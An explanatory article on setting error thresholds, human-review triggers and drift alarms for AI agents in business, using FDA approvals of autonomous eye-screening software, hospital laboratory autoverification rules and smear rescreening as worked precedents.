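# Error thresholds and human-review triggers for AI agents in business workflows

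## What error thresholds and review triggers decide

An error threshold is a limit on how often a system may be wrong. A review trigger is a rule that sends a particular result or action to a person to check. Organisations need both when software takes over work that employees used to do or check. Wrong payments and records go out unnoticed if the rules are too loose, but if they are too tight, people check nearly everything and the software saves little work.

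The software in question is increasingly an AI agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as paying an invoice or changing a record. Each step that changes something outside the agent is an action. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST similarly described agent systems as able to plan and act on their own in ways that affect real-world systems. A month later, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative"*, NIST wrote that agents could already work for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Computer Weekly, reporting on Singapore's guidance for agents, gave updating customer databases and processing payments as business examples.

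Unlike software that only returns an answer, an agent can act on its own mistakes. If a chatbot gets a supplier's bank details wrong, somebody still has to read the answer before any money moves, and may notice the error. An agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the money. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of when language models hand decisions back to people, points out that whenever an agent calls a tool or commits a change, it has chosen to go ahead instead of asking, even if nobody framed that as a choice. Without a policy, the model's own tendencies determine that choice.

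### Three decisions that look like one

When a shop hires a cashier, a supervisor might stand by the till at first and let the cashier work alone only after ten evenings in a row on which the cash matches the receipts. This requirement is an acceptance bar, the performance a system has to demonstrate before it may work without review. The cashier then works alone, but a review trigger requires the supervisor's signature on any refund above $100. If the till comes up short on four evenings out of six some months later, the supervisor returns to watching it. The rule that brings the supervisor back is an alarm, which reacts to a change in the overall error rate, for example by restoring review.

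Each decision needs different evidence. Setting the acceptance bar requires a collection of past cases with known right answers. A review trigger can use only what is visible about one case when it comes up. An alarm needs a run of recent cases, and it can go off even when no single case looked odd.

An acceptable overall error rate does not show that a particular output can skip human review. Suppose an office has an agent that updates customers' addresses, and 10 of its last 1,000 changes were wrong. That 1% error rate might well meet the office's threshold. But 20 of those changes came from handwritten forms, and 6 of the 20 were wrong, so the relevant error rate for the next handwritten form is 30%. Conversely, sending every low-confidence output to a person does not show that the remaining outputs are safe. A firm can know that only after someone has checked some of them.

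Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, separate the first two decisions, the acceptance bar and the trigger. In their setting, one AI component proposes an answer and a second one scores it. The acceptance bar is applied before deployment. Human experts judge a batch of pilot answers, and a statistical test on those judgements determines which release rules are acceptable. Each rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. A rule passes only if the evidence indicates that the error rate among the answers it would release is below a tolerance the organisation has chosen, which is 5% in their case study of questions about financial reports. The trigger applies once the organisation has adopted a rule. If an answer reaches the minimum score within the allowed attempts, it is released, and otherwise the task goes to a person.

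As the experts judged more pilot answers, the average share of tasks released without review under the approved rule rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. The AI components hadn't changed for the better, but the organisation had stronger grounds for trusting some of the rules. Meeting an error threshold depends on the amount of evidence as well as the quality of the system, so a capable system with little test evidence may warrant little autonomy.

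Cho and Sun also tried simpler rules that relied on scores alone, releasing an answer after consistently high scores. These rules either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated at most 1.30% of the tasks. Cho and Sun also show that raising the minimum score does not guarantee a lower error rate among the released answers, so making the trigger stricter may not fix a quality problem.

Real triggers usually depend on more than a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule in which the agent hands over to a human if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, even a confident agent has to ask before permanently deleting a customer's file.

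Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the AI components and their execution rules stay fixed after calibration, and that new tasks resemble the pilot tasks. Neither assumption is safe for long in a business, because a vendor may update the model or the firm may start taking orders from another country. The approval then rests on conditions that no longer hold, and neither the error threshold nor the review trigger would reveal this. The firm therefore also needs an alarm to detect drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that alters its error rate.

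Official guidance separates at least some of these decisions. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of the country's framework for agents, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) puts baseline testing under technical controls and checkpoints for human approval under accountability.

### What counts as an error, and how to count it

The error rate is the share of outputs or actions of a stated kind that are wrong by a stated standard. In Cho and Sun's case study, about 242 of every 1,000 questions would be answered without human review, and about 3 of those answers would be wrong. That is 1.2% of the released answers and 0.3% of all the questions. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will probably quote the lower one. The lower figure also favors systems that send more tasks to people, since a system that sent every task to a person would score 0%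 while saving no work.

"Wrong by a stated standard" needs a judge. Medicine has the term reference standard for the best available judgement of the right answer, against which testers count errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA, illustrates the counting in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, with an example of 220 people:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
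| Test positive | 44 | 1 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 |

The test flagged 1 healthy person, a false positive, and missed 7 ill people, who are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, 44 of 51 or 86.3%, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, 168 of 169 or 99.4%. Both are estimates from a sample, and with only 51 ill people in the study, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%.

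Two numbers are needed because a single error rate hides the more harmful errors. The test was wrong for 8 people out of 220, or 3.6%, which sounds acceptable, yet it missed about one ill person in seven. The single rate also changes with the mix of cases. The FDA reworks its example with four times as many healthy people and the same test. On those figures there are 11 errors among 727 people, or 1.5%, so the error rate more than halves even though the test is no better. An agent's error rate can fall in the same way during a month of easy invoices.

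The same terms apply to a review trigger, which is a test for wrong actions. If the office with the address agent sends all handwritten forms to a clerk, the trigger selects 6 of the 10 wrong changes, a sensitivity of 60%. It leaves 976 of the 990 correct changes alone, a specificity of 98.6%. The 14 correct changes sent to the clerk are false positives and take a little time to review. The 4 wrong changes that the trigger misses are false negatives, and the harm they do depends on what a wrong address leads to.

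That last quantity, the error cost, is the average loss from one wrong action of a given kind, after the organisation has reversed whatever it can. Suppose that of 10 wrong addresses, 8 each take a $5 phone call to correct and 2 each lose a parcel worth $130. The total loss is $300, so the error cost is $30. Whether a system is good enough depends on both its error rate and its error cost. One wrong action in a hundred is tolerable if the error cost is $30, but probably not if it is $30,000.

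A reference standard can itself be unreliable. According to the FDA's guidance, comparing a new test with an imperfect method measures only how often they agree, and they can agree and both be wrong. In the FDA's example, the two gave the same answer for 211 of 220 people, and both were wrong for 7 of those 211. A firm has the same problem if it scores its agent against what its clerks did last year. If the clerks always booked a certain expense to the wrong account, an agent that copies them is scored as correct.

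Calibration is agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 actions it gives 90% confidence should turn out right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how readily it handed decisions over. Those beliefs ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average (80% believed, 78% actual), but only because large errors cancelled out. In particular groups of cases, its belief was up to 38 percentage points too low or up to 27 points too high. So a trigger such as "ask below 90% confidence" can be badly off for one kind of task even if average confidence matches average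 accuracy.

### Review before an action, inspection afterwards

A person can review an agent's action before it takes effect or inspect it afterwards. In a review, the agent prepares the action and waits for the person's approval. Inspection may cover only a sample of completed actions.

Amazon's cloud business AWS, in its guidance *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but an operator gets a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The middle tier can seem to offer more supervision than it does, because the operator has no say before the action happens. The notice's usefulness depends on how much someone can still undo after reading it.

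Only review before the agent acts can prevent a loss outright, but it takes reviewers' time and delays all the work, including the work that was fine. It also needs a rule for when a reviewer doesn't respond. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. More review is not always better. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people click "approve" by reflex if they get too many requests, while irreversible damage gets through if they get too few.

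Inspecting an agent's actions afterwards cannot stop mistakes, but it can measure how often the agent is wrong on actions nobody reviewed, which review beforehand cannot do. In the address office, the clerk sees 20 handwritten forms and finds 6 mistakes. That 30% error rate applies only to the handwritten forms, not to the other 980 changes. To estimate the error rate for those changes, the office needs a random audit, which checks a random sample of the actions that no trigger selected. If 4 of the 980 are wrong, a sample of 200 would include about one mistake.

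Diagnostic researchers call the same problem verification bias. If they apply the reference standard to only some of the subjects, and the test results influenced which ones, the simple formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased answers. One remedy in the FDA's guidance is to check every case in which two methods disagree, plus a random sample of those in which they agree, and adjust the calculation to account for the sampling. The equivalent for an agent is to review the cases the trigger selects and also audit some of the cases it doesn't. An alarm should track the audit results.

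In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks them to audit this oversight regularly, because people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far.

### Why diagnostic software is a useful precedent

Few businesses have much practice in using numbers to decide that a machine's judgement may stand without a person checking it, but medical regulators have some. In its glossary of digital health and AI, the FDA distinguishes assistive AI, which gives a human decision-maker suggestions or information, from autonomous AI, such as a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. The agency has authorised an autonomous product under stated numerical conditions. This product, IDx-DR,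 detects eye disease caused by diabetes and needs no clinician to interpret the image. In the trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it had to exceed a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, both set in advance.

The precedent fits agents imperfectly. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), IDx-DR gives one of two results: see an eye professional, or come back for screening in 12 months. A false positive leads to an examination by a specialist, who can correct it. A business agent may send an email, change a price and pay a bill within the same minute. An error in each has different consequences, and often no specialist sees the case afterward. The agent therefore needs a separate error threshold for each kind of action, rather than one pair of percentages for everything it does. Most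 offices have not yet recorded what the right answers would have been.

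## How regulators set the bar for diagnostic software

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The trial formally tested whether the data could rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Short accounts usually treat the trial's higher figures, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, as the pass marks, and the software's results did exceed both. Anyone adapting the method for a business agent needs to distinguish these higher figures from the values used in the formal test.

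### How the trial worked

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The software had to identify people with more than mild retinopathy.

The clinics' own staff, who had no experience photographing eyes, took the photographs after four hours of training. This made the test realistic but harder. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a more demanding reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients. A firm should probably expect a similar drop when it moves an agent from a vendor's benchmark to its own invoices.

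The reference standard came from an independent reading centre in Wisconsin. Professional photographers used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three experienced readers graded these pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output.

IDx, which developed the software, paid for the trial, and the lead author was a shareholder and director of the company. An outside contractor therefore locked the software before the trial began, held the results in escrow and denied the company access to both until the data were final. Without the lock, IDx could have changed the software during the trial, and the measured accuracy would then have reflected a mix of versions.

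Partway through the trial, a statistician who could see neither the software's results nor the disease grades told the sites to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar. It needed more people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Recruiting sicker patients can distort specificity, so the analysis plan included a correction.

### The floor and the target

In a trial like this, the acceptance bar is a null hypothesis, a claim that the data must contradict before the device passes. The null hypotheses here were that the software's true sensitivity was below 75% and that its true specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed only if the data rejected both.

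Each test was one-sided at the 2.5% level. If the true sensitivity were exactly 75%, the software would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A one-sided test is enough because the software only has to exceed a minimum accuracy.

The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which can be thought of as targets. They mattered for planning. A trial with too few patients will often fail a good device, so statisticians assume a level of true performance and work out how many patients would give a device that good a high chance of passing. That chance is called power. A standard formula for the number of patients is

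$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the floor and $p_1$ the target. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% test, and $z_\beta$ is 1.04 for 85% power or 1.28 for 90%. With a floor of 75%, a target of 85% and 85% power, the formula gives 149 people with the disease. With 77.5%, 82.5% and 90% power, it gives 682 people without it. Abràmoff and colleagues list exactly these two sample sizes, with a stated power of at least 85%.

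The distance between floor and target strongly affects the required sample size, because the formula squares it. The gap was ten points for sensitivity and five for specificity, which is mostly why the trial needed more than four times as many healthy people as people with the disease. Healthy people are also easier to find in a primary care clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the targets reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements, so the bar depended partly on how much evidence the company could realistically collect.

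The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The study included fewer people without the disease than the planned 682, but this made no difference because specificity was 13 points above its floor.

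The trial succeeded even though the 95% interval for sensitivity reaches down to 81.8%, well below 85%, because the floor was 75%. Passing a one-sided 2.5% test in effect requires the lower end of that interval to be above the floor. The same data would have failed against an 85% floor, where the software would have had to find about 179 of the 198 people (90%) to pass. Against the 75% floor, 161 (81%) would have been enough.

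The result is therefore strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%. The best guess is that it is also above 85%, but the evidence for that is weaker. Some devices that fall short of the target can still pass the floor. With 198 diseased patients, a device with a true sensitivity of 80% would have passed this test about one time in three.

The FDA called 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which is available in *IDx-DR*, a page from Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records. A reader who saw only that summary would reasonably mistake these figures for the floors.

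### When the software gives no result

IDx-DR has a third possible output, "insufficient quality". A separate algorithm checks the photographs before the diagnostic one uses them. If they are not good enough, the operator tries again, up to three times. The operator then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has three more attempts. If none of this works, the software does not give a diagnosis.

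The software gave no result for 33 of the 852 people for whom the reading centre had a grade, or about 4%. A missing result is a review trigger built into the product. Under the instructions summarised by the FDA, a patient without a result must be retested immediately or referred to an eye professional.

The 87.2% sensitivity excludes the 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Whether leaving them out is fair depends on what the clinic does with them. If it refers them all, the ten ill people reach a specialist and the raw sensitivity becomes 183 of 208, or 88.0%. But 23 more healthy people are also referred, which lowers the raw specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%. If the clinic sends all 33 home and nobody follows up, the ten are missed cases, and the raw sensitivity falls to 173 of 208, or 83.2%. The same question arises for an agent that declines doubtful invoices, since somebody has to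 handle them.

A developer can also easily make software look accurate by having it refuse every difficult image, so the share of people who get a result should be reported alongside sensitivity and specificity. IDx's plan for testing the product with new operators required usable photographs from at least 80% of people, and the trial reached 96%. People without a result also differ from those who get one. Among the 73 people who completed the procedures but were excluded from the main analysis, nearly half had clouded lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of those included.

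The other 40 of those 73 people had no grade from the reading centre, so nobody could say whether the software was right about them. Abràmoff and colleagues tried the worst case, in which the software was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, and specificity was 89.8%. Both still cleared their floors, though sensitivity did so by less than two points. (The FDA's summary divides the 73 people slightly differently, into 35 without a grade and 38 without a software result in some places, but has the same worst-case percentages.)

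This worst case does not cover the people whose result was "insufficient quality". If their ten cases of disease also counted as misses, sensitivity would be about 77% and the lower end of its interval would drop below 75%. This assumption is extreme, and I wouldn't expect a regulator to insist on it when the instructions require a referral. But it shows how much a pass can depend on how a study counts missing answers.

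### Why missed disease and false alarms had different bars

In the FDA's assessment, as Innolitics reproduces it, a false negative may delay diagnosis and treatment. The agency accepted this risk partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it. The FDA saw no significant risk to the patient from a false positive, because people with diabetes should see an eye professional once a year anyway. It did mention that needless referrals could lead to alarm fatigue.

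Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the safety criterion because missing disease is the more harmful error. Sensitivity had a higher target than specificity (85% against 82.5%) but a lower floor (75% against 77.5%), probably because a narrower gap between its target and floor would have required many more people with undiagnosed disease.

Counting all missed cases equally also overstates the harm. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Most of the 25 people it missed had less advanced disease, for which a year's delay does less harm.

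To compare the software with doctors, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies rather than results from the trial. In those studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading standard. They add that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. The realistic alternative to the software was therefore an examination by a doctor who would miss many cases, or no examination.

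IDx-DR did not have to beat ophthalmologists to pass. The comparison with doctors is a reasonable argument for accepting 87%, but it is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the doctors in those studies saw different patients and their results of 33% and 73% are too far apart to serve as one human baseline.

*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) compared ophthalmologists with a later product, EyeArt, on the same eyes, using part of EyeArt's trial. General ophthalmologists found 35 of 170 diseased eyes, while EyeArt flagged 164. Retina specialists did better, finding 22 of 37, but EyeArt flagged 36 of the same 37. EyeArt did worse on healthy eyes, raising 83 false alarms among 608, while the general ophthalmologists raised one.

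Employees of Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt, co-wrote the study. The reference standard may also have favoured the software, because both relied on photographs, whereas the doctors looked into the eye. Even so, the gap in sensitivity is too large for this to explain easily. The study can't support a general claim that the software is "better than doctors", because that depends on how many false alarms one is willing to accept for each extra case found. A firm comparing an agent with its clerks would likewise need to count missed cases and false alarms for both, on the same work.

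### Later devices and the equivalence route

IDx-DR went through the FDA's De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with no suitable predecessor on the market. Once the FDA authorised it, other companies could use it as a predicate, an earlier device to which they show their own is "substantially equivalent". EyeArt reached the market this way in 2020, and AEYE-DS did in 2022. They look for the same level of disease, but their trials had different performance thresholds.

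| Device | Sensitivity bar | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity bar | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | floor 75%, target 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | floor 77.5%, target 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| EyeArt, without eye drops | 90% | 95.5% (92.4–98.5%) | 82.5% | 85.0% (82.6–87.4%) |
| AEYE-DS, one image per eye | floor 82% | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) | floor 87% | 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) |
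| AEYE-DS, two images per eye | floor 82% | 94.7% (85.6–98.2%) | floor 87% | 88.6% (85.2–91.4%) |

EyeArt's results come from *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021). The bars of 90% and 82.5% come from the Physics World article *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, which describes them only as predetermined end points. That could mean minimums or targets. The outcome is the same either way, because the lower ends of both confidence intervals are above the bars, though only by a tenth of a point for specificity.

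AEYE Health's protocol for AEYE-DS, *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), explicitly aimed to rule out a sensitivity of 82% or less and a specificity of 87% or less. These floors are much higher than those for IDx-DR. The lower limit for IDx-DR's sensitivity was 81.8%, so it would have narrowly missed the floor set for AEYE-DS, which later claimed equivalence to it.

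AEYE-DS can use one or two images per eye. With one image, it found 53 of 57 people with the disease and met the sensitivity and specificity goals. With two, it met the sensitivity goal, but the lower limit for specificity was 85.2%, below the required 87%. The FDA still cleared the product, with instructions that allow either option. In its summary, available in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the company argues that the lower specificity only means some unnecessary eye examinations, while sensitivity is even higher than with one image.

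That is a sensible argument about the relative harm of the two errors. But the company goes too far when it adds that the device will not miss people who have the disease, since a sensitivity of 94.7% means it missed 3 of the 57 people who had it.

The EyeArt application shows how equivalence works. According to the summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, Eyenuk designed its trial for the De Novo process because no predicate existed when the trial began. By the time it applied, IDx-DR was available as a predicate. Eyenuk then narrowed the analysis to 655 participants who better matched the intended users, and compared EyeArt with IDx-DR point by point. The two products had the same intended use. Their differences, such as EyeArt giving a result for each eye instead of each patient, could not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the trial data had to support them.

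A company that shows its device is equivalent to an earlier one, the predicate, does not have to justify autonomous screening again. Regulators use the predicate's performance as a reference point rather than an exact minimum, and comparisons across trials can mislead. When AEYE-DS flagged someone, it was right 60% of the time with one image per eye, against 73% for IDx-DR. AEYE-DS looks worse on this measure mainly because only 12% of the people in its trial had the disease, compared with 24% in the IDx-DR trial, where recruiters sought sicker patients.

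Small groups also make accuracy estimates uncertain. Among the EyeArt participants whom primary care sites enrolled in sequence, the software found all 11 diseased eyes, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 74.1%.

A new version can in turn use the previous one as its predicate. For a 2023 update, listed in Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*, Eyenuk reanalysed data from the same 655 participants. A business does something similar when it approves each new agent because it is about as good as the last one, and it keeps any flaws in the original standard.

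### Software that assists a clinician

Software that only advises a clinician needs different evidence, because the clinician still makes the decision. The software's own accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians decide better with its help. Developers often test this with a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same past cases with and without the software, usually some weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. The developer then compares both sets of answers with a reference standard.

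In an invented example, radiologists working alone find 80 of 100 tumours. The software marks 90, including 15 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. But the radiologists have learned to distrust its marks, and they accept only 6 of those 15. With the software's help they find 86, which is more than they found alone but fewer than the software marked. A reader study measures the improvement from 80 to 86, along with any change in false alarms.

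The result applies to the software and the radiologists together. It would not justify removing the radiologists, since nobody has tested what happens to the software's false alarms without them there to dismiss them. Similarly, if an agent drafts payments and a clerk approves them, a good record is evidence about the agent and the clerk together. A firm that wants to remove the clerk has to find out how often the drafts were wrong before the clerk corrected them.

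### Is there one acceptable error rate?

Eye-screening devices are a good test of whether regulators hold AI to a common error rate, because one agency reviews them and they do nearly the same job. If a common rate existed anywhere, it should show up among these devices.

The FDA does not hold diagnostic software to a single accuracy threshold. The known minimums for sensitivity are 75% and 82%, and the agency accepted a mode of AEYE-DS that missed its own specificity goal. The regulation that covers these products sets no minimum either, leaving the numbers to the individual application. It requires companies to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with a confidence interval, and to test under the expected conditions of use. Companies must also examine how results vary with the operator and the camera, provide training, and have a protocol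 for judging later software changes.

It isn't obvious which error rate to standardise. IDx-DR was wrong about 90 of the 819 people in the main analysis, or 11%. It missed 13% of those with the disease. Of the people it cleared, 4.3% had the disease, and this rate matters most to a patient who has been told to come back in a year. The same rate for AEYE-DS with one image per eye was 1.1%, partly because a smaller share of the people in its trial had the disease.

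The FDA accepted these errors because a repeat screening or a specialist's examination would normally follow. A 13% miss rate would be much harder to defend for a disease that kills within days. It would also be hard to defend for an agent that approves supplier payments, if nobody reviewed the 13% of fraudulent invoices it let through.

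## When hospitals and laboratories send a machine's result to a person

IDx-DR's "insufficient quality" output triggers review for only one reason, an unusable photograph. Hospital laboratories must guard against many more causes of error. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay tests* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish university hospital laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month, which leaves specialists little time for each one. The laboratory therefore uses autoverification, in which software releases a test result to the doctor unless a rule holds it for a specialist to check.

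The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes guidelines on how to do this. *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006) covers how to design and test the rules in general, and a later guideline, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, covers separate fields such as chemistry and haematology. In both, CLSI advises each laboratory to fit the rules to its own patients, so there is no standard set of limits to copy.

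### A potassium test, rule by rule

Potassium is a good example because a very high level can stop the heart, and a badly handled blood sample can produce a high reading in a healthy person. In this example, a patient's level was 4.2 mmol/L last month, the laboratory's normal range is 3.5 to 5.1, and the laboratory treats anything above 6.0 as an emergency. These numbers are invented, but the rules below are the Turkish laboratory's.

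| New result | Rules that hold it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | none | the software releases it |
| 4.9 | delta check | a specialist reviews it |
| 5.3 | range limit, delta check | a specialist reviews it |
| 6.4 | critical value, range limit, delta check | staff notify the doctor and a specialist verifies it |
| 7.4, with very low calcium | all of these, plus a contamination rule | a specialist checks for a spoiled sample |

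The software applies all the rules at once, holds a result that breaks any of them, and tells the specialist which rule was broken. If the laboratory repeats a test after holding the first result, the repeat also goes to a specialist, whatever it shows, so nobody can get a doubtful result released by rerunning the test until it passes.

Some rules concern the measurement rather than the patient. Staff regularly test control samples whose potassium level they already know, and the software stops releasing results if the readings are too far off. The analyser flags problems it detects, such as a clot. Another check estimates how many red blood cells have burst in the sample, because burst cells release potassium and raise the reading.

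The range limit holds results outside the normal range. For most tests, the Turkish laboratory widens this range by the measurement error it allows, but not for potassium. Laboratories can also base the limits on past results. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, a laboratory calculated the ranges that contained 90%, 95% and 99% of its thyroid results from six years, and chose the limits with specialists in hormone disorders.

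A critical value is a result that needs urgent medical attention. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* rule out automatic release of critical values. A person has to verify the result and report it to the doctor immediately, even if nothing suggests a mistake. The rule exists because an error would do so much harm, and it would apply even if the analyser were almost always right.

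A delta check compares the new result with the patient's last one. The Turkish laboratory looks back 90 days and holds a potassium result that has changed by more than 14.4%. In the example, 4.9 is a normal level, but it is 16.7% higher than 4.2. The limit comes from a formula:

$$\text{limit} = z \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_W^2}$$

$CV_A$ is the analyser's own variation and $CV_W$ is the natural variation within a healthy person, both as percentages. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. The laboratory uses a $z$ of 1.96, for 95% confidence, so a limit of 14.4% implies a combined variation of about 5.2%. At that confidence level, roughly one repeat test in twenty will break the limit by chance when the patient's health hasn't changed.

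A higher confidence level gives a wider limit and fewer false alarms, but more real errors get through. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, a study of a test for long-term blood sugar, used 99%. This set the limit at a change of 8.5%, which about 1.2% of results exceeded. A fixed limit of half a percentage point, also a reasonable definition of a big change, would have held 4.6% of results, almost four times as many.

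According to the Croatian recommendations, the handling errors that delta checks most often detect are samples from the wrong patient and samples diluted by a drip. The recommendations advise using delta checks for frequently ordered tests whose results stay fairly steady in each person but differ between people. If a nurse swaps two patients' tubes, both results may be normal, and only the comparison with each patient's earlier results would look unusual. A similar check could compare an agent's payment to a supplier with that supplier's previous invoices.

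The contamination rule holds a potassium result above 7 if calcium, magnesium or a particular enzyme is also low. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that binds calcium and often comes as a potassium salt. If EDTA gets into the wrong sample, potassium appears very high and calcium very low. Without the rule, a specialist might see that the result is critical without realising it is false.

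### What a release rate leaves out

The Turkish laboratory's software released 71.1% of individual results without review, but cleared every result for only 21% of tubes. One tube often supplies many tests, and a single held result sends the tube's report to a specialist. Çinpolat cites an estimate that a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. If each range excludes 5% of healthy people, the expected figure is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

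The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an agent needs ten actions to process an order, and each action independently has a 90% chance of avoiding human review, only about 35% of orders will go through without a person. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 90% of actions are automated even though staff still handle about two-thirds of the orders.

Release rates also varied by test. The software released 97.7% of LDL cholesterol results but only 47.9% of glucose results, mainly because the laboratory often didn't know whether the patient had eaten. The software also had no access to diagnoses, so it held results that were abnormal but expected for the patient's known illness. Both problems came from missing information that the hospital already had or could have collected, so better measurements wouldn't have helped.

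The time savings were modest. The median time from receiving a sample to verifying the result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

None of these figures shows how often the software released a wrong result. Çinpolat acknowledges that the laboratory could not calculate this, because it did not compare the software's decision with a specialist's for every sample. In the blood sugar study, the software passed 78.8% to 83.7% of 47,887 samples, depending on the version. Experienced operators then evaluated the samples that one version had held, so this study also gives no error rate for the samples that version passed.

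Specialists are an imperfect reference standard too. Çinpolat cites earlier work in which seven reviewers' agreement with a set of autoverification rules ranged from minimal to moderate.

The Turkish laboratory did find one kind of wrongly released result during its six months of testing, when the software displayed its decision beside each result and specialists still verified the results themselves. The laboratory was still widening the range limits for potassium and similar tests. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply sometimes shifted the readings slightly. The software kept approving these results because the shifts were too small to break the range limit or the delta check. People noticed the problem during manual review, and the laboratory narrowed the range.

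That was a sensible fix, but it only helps with results near the edge of the range. A reading that shifts from 4.2 to 4.4, for example, still doesn't break any rule.

### Rechecking smears that looked normal

Cervical screening has long had an answer to this problem. In a smear test, a screener examines cells on a slide for signs of cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most slides are negative, and nobody would normally look at those again, so an abnormal slide misread as negative would go unnoticed. US federal rules therefore require laboratories to have a supervisor or an experienced screener rescreen 10% of the cases their screeners interpret as negative.

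A standard proposed by the Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, would require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of negative slides. The rechecked slides would have to include some drawn at random from the laboratory's whole caseload and some from women at increased risk of cervical cancer.

The random cases and the high-risk cases serve different purposes. Suppose a laboratory reports 10,000 smears as negative in a year, and 50 of those reports are wrong. A random tenth would include only about 5 of the 50, so about 45 women would still have a wrong result. But if the second reader finds all 5, the laboratory can estimate its error rate at about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Rechecking 1,000 high-risk women instead would probably find more missed disease, but, like the address office's check of handwritten forms, it wouldn't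 give the overall error rate. A laboratory that does both should count the results separately.

Under federal rules, a screener whose rechecked slides contain too many errors can also be limited to fewer slides. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* gives the general limit as 100 slides a day, which the federal guidance describes as an absolute maximum rather than a target. Each screener's supervisor must set a personal limit, based partly on how that person's negative cases fared in the 10% review, and reassess it at least every six months.

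New York may go further. The Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed revisions in August that would allow at most 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours. That is an average of at least six minutes per slide.

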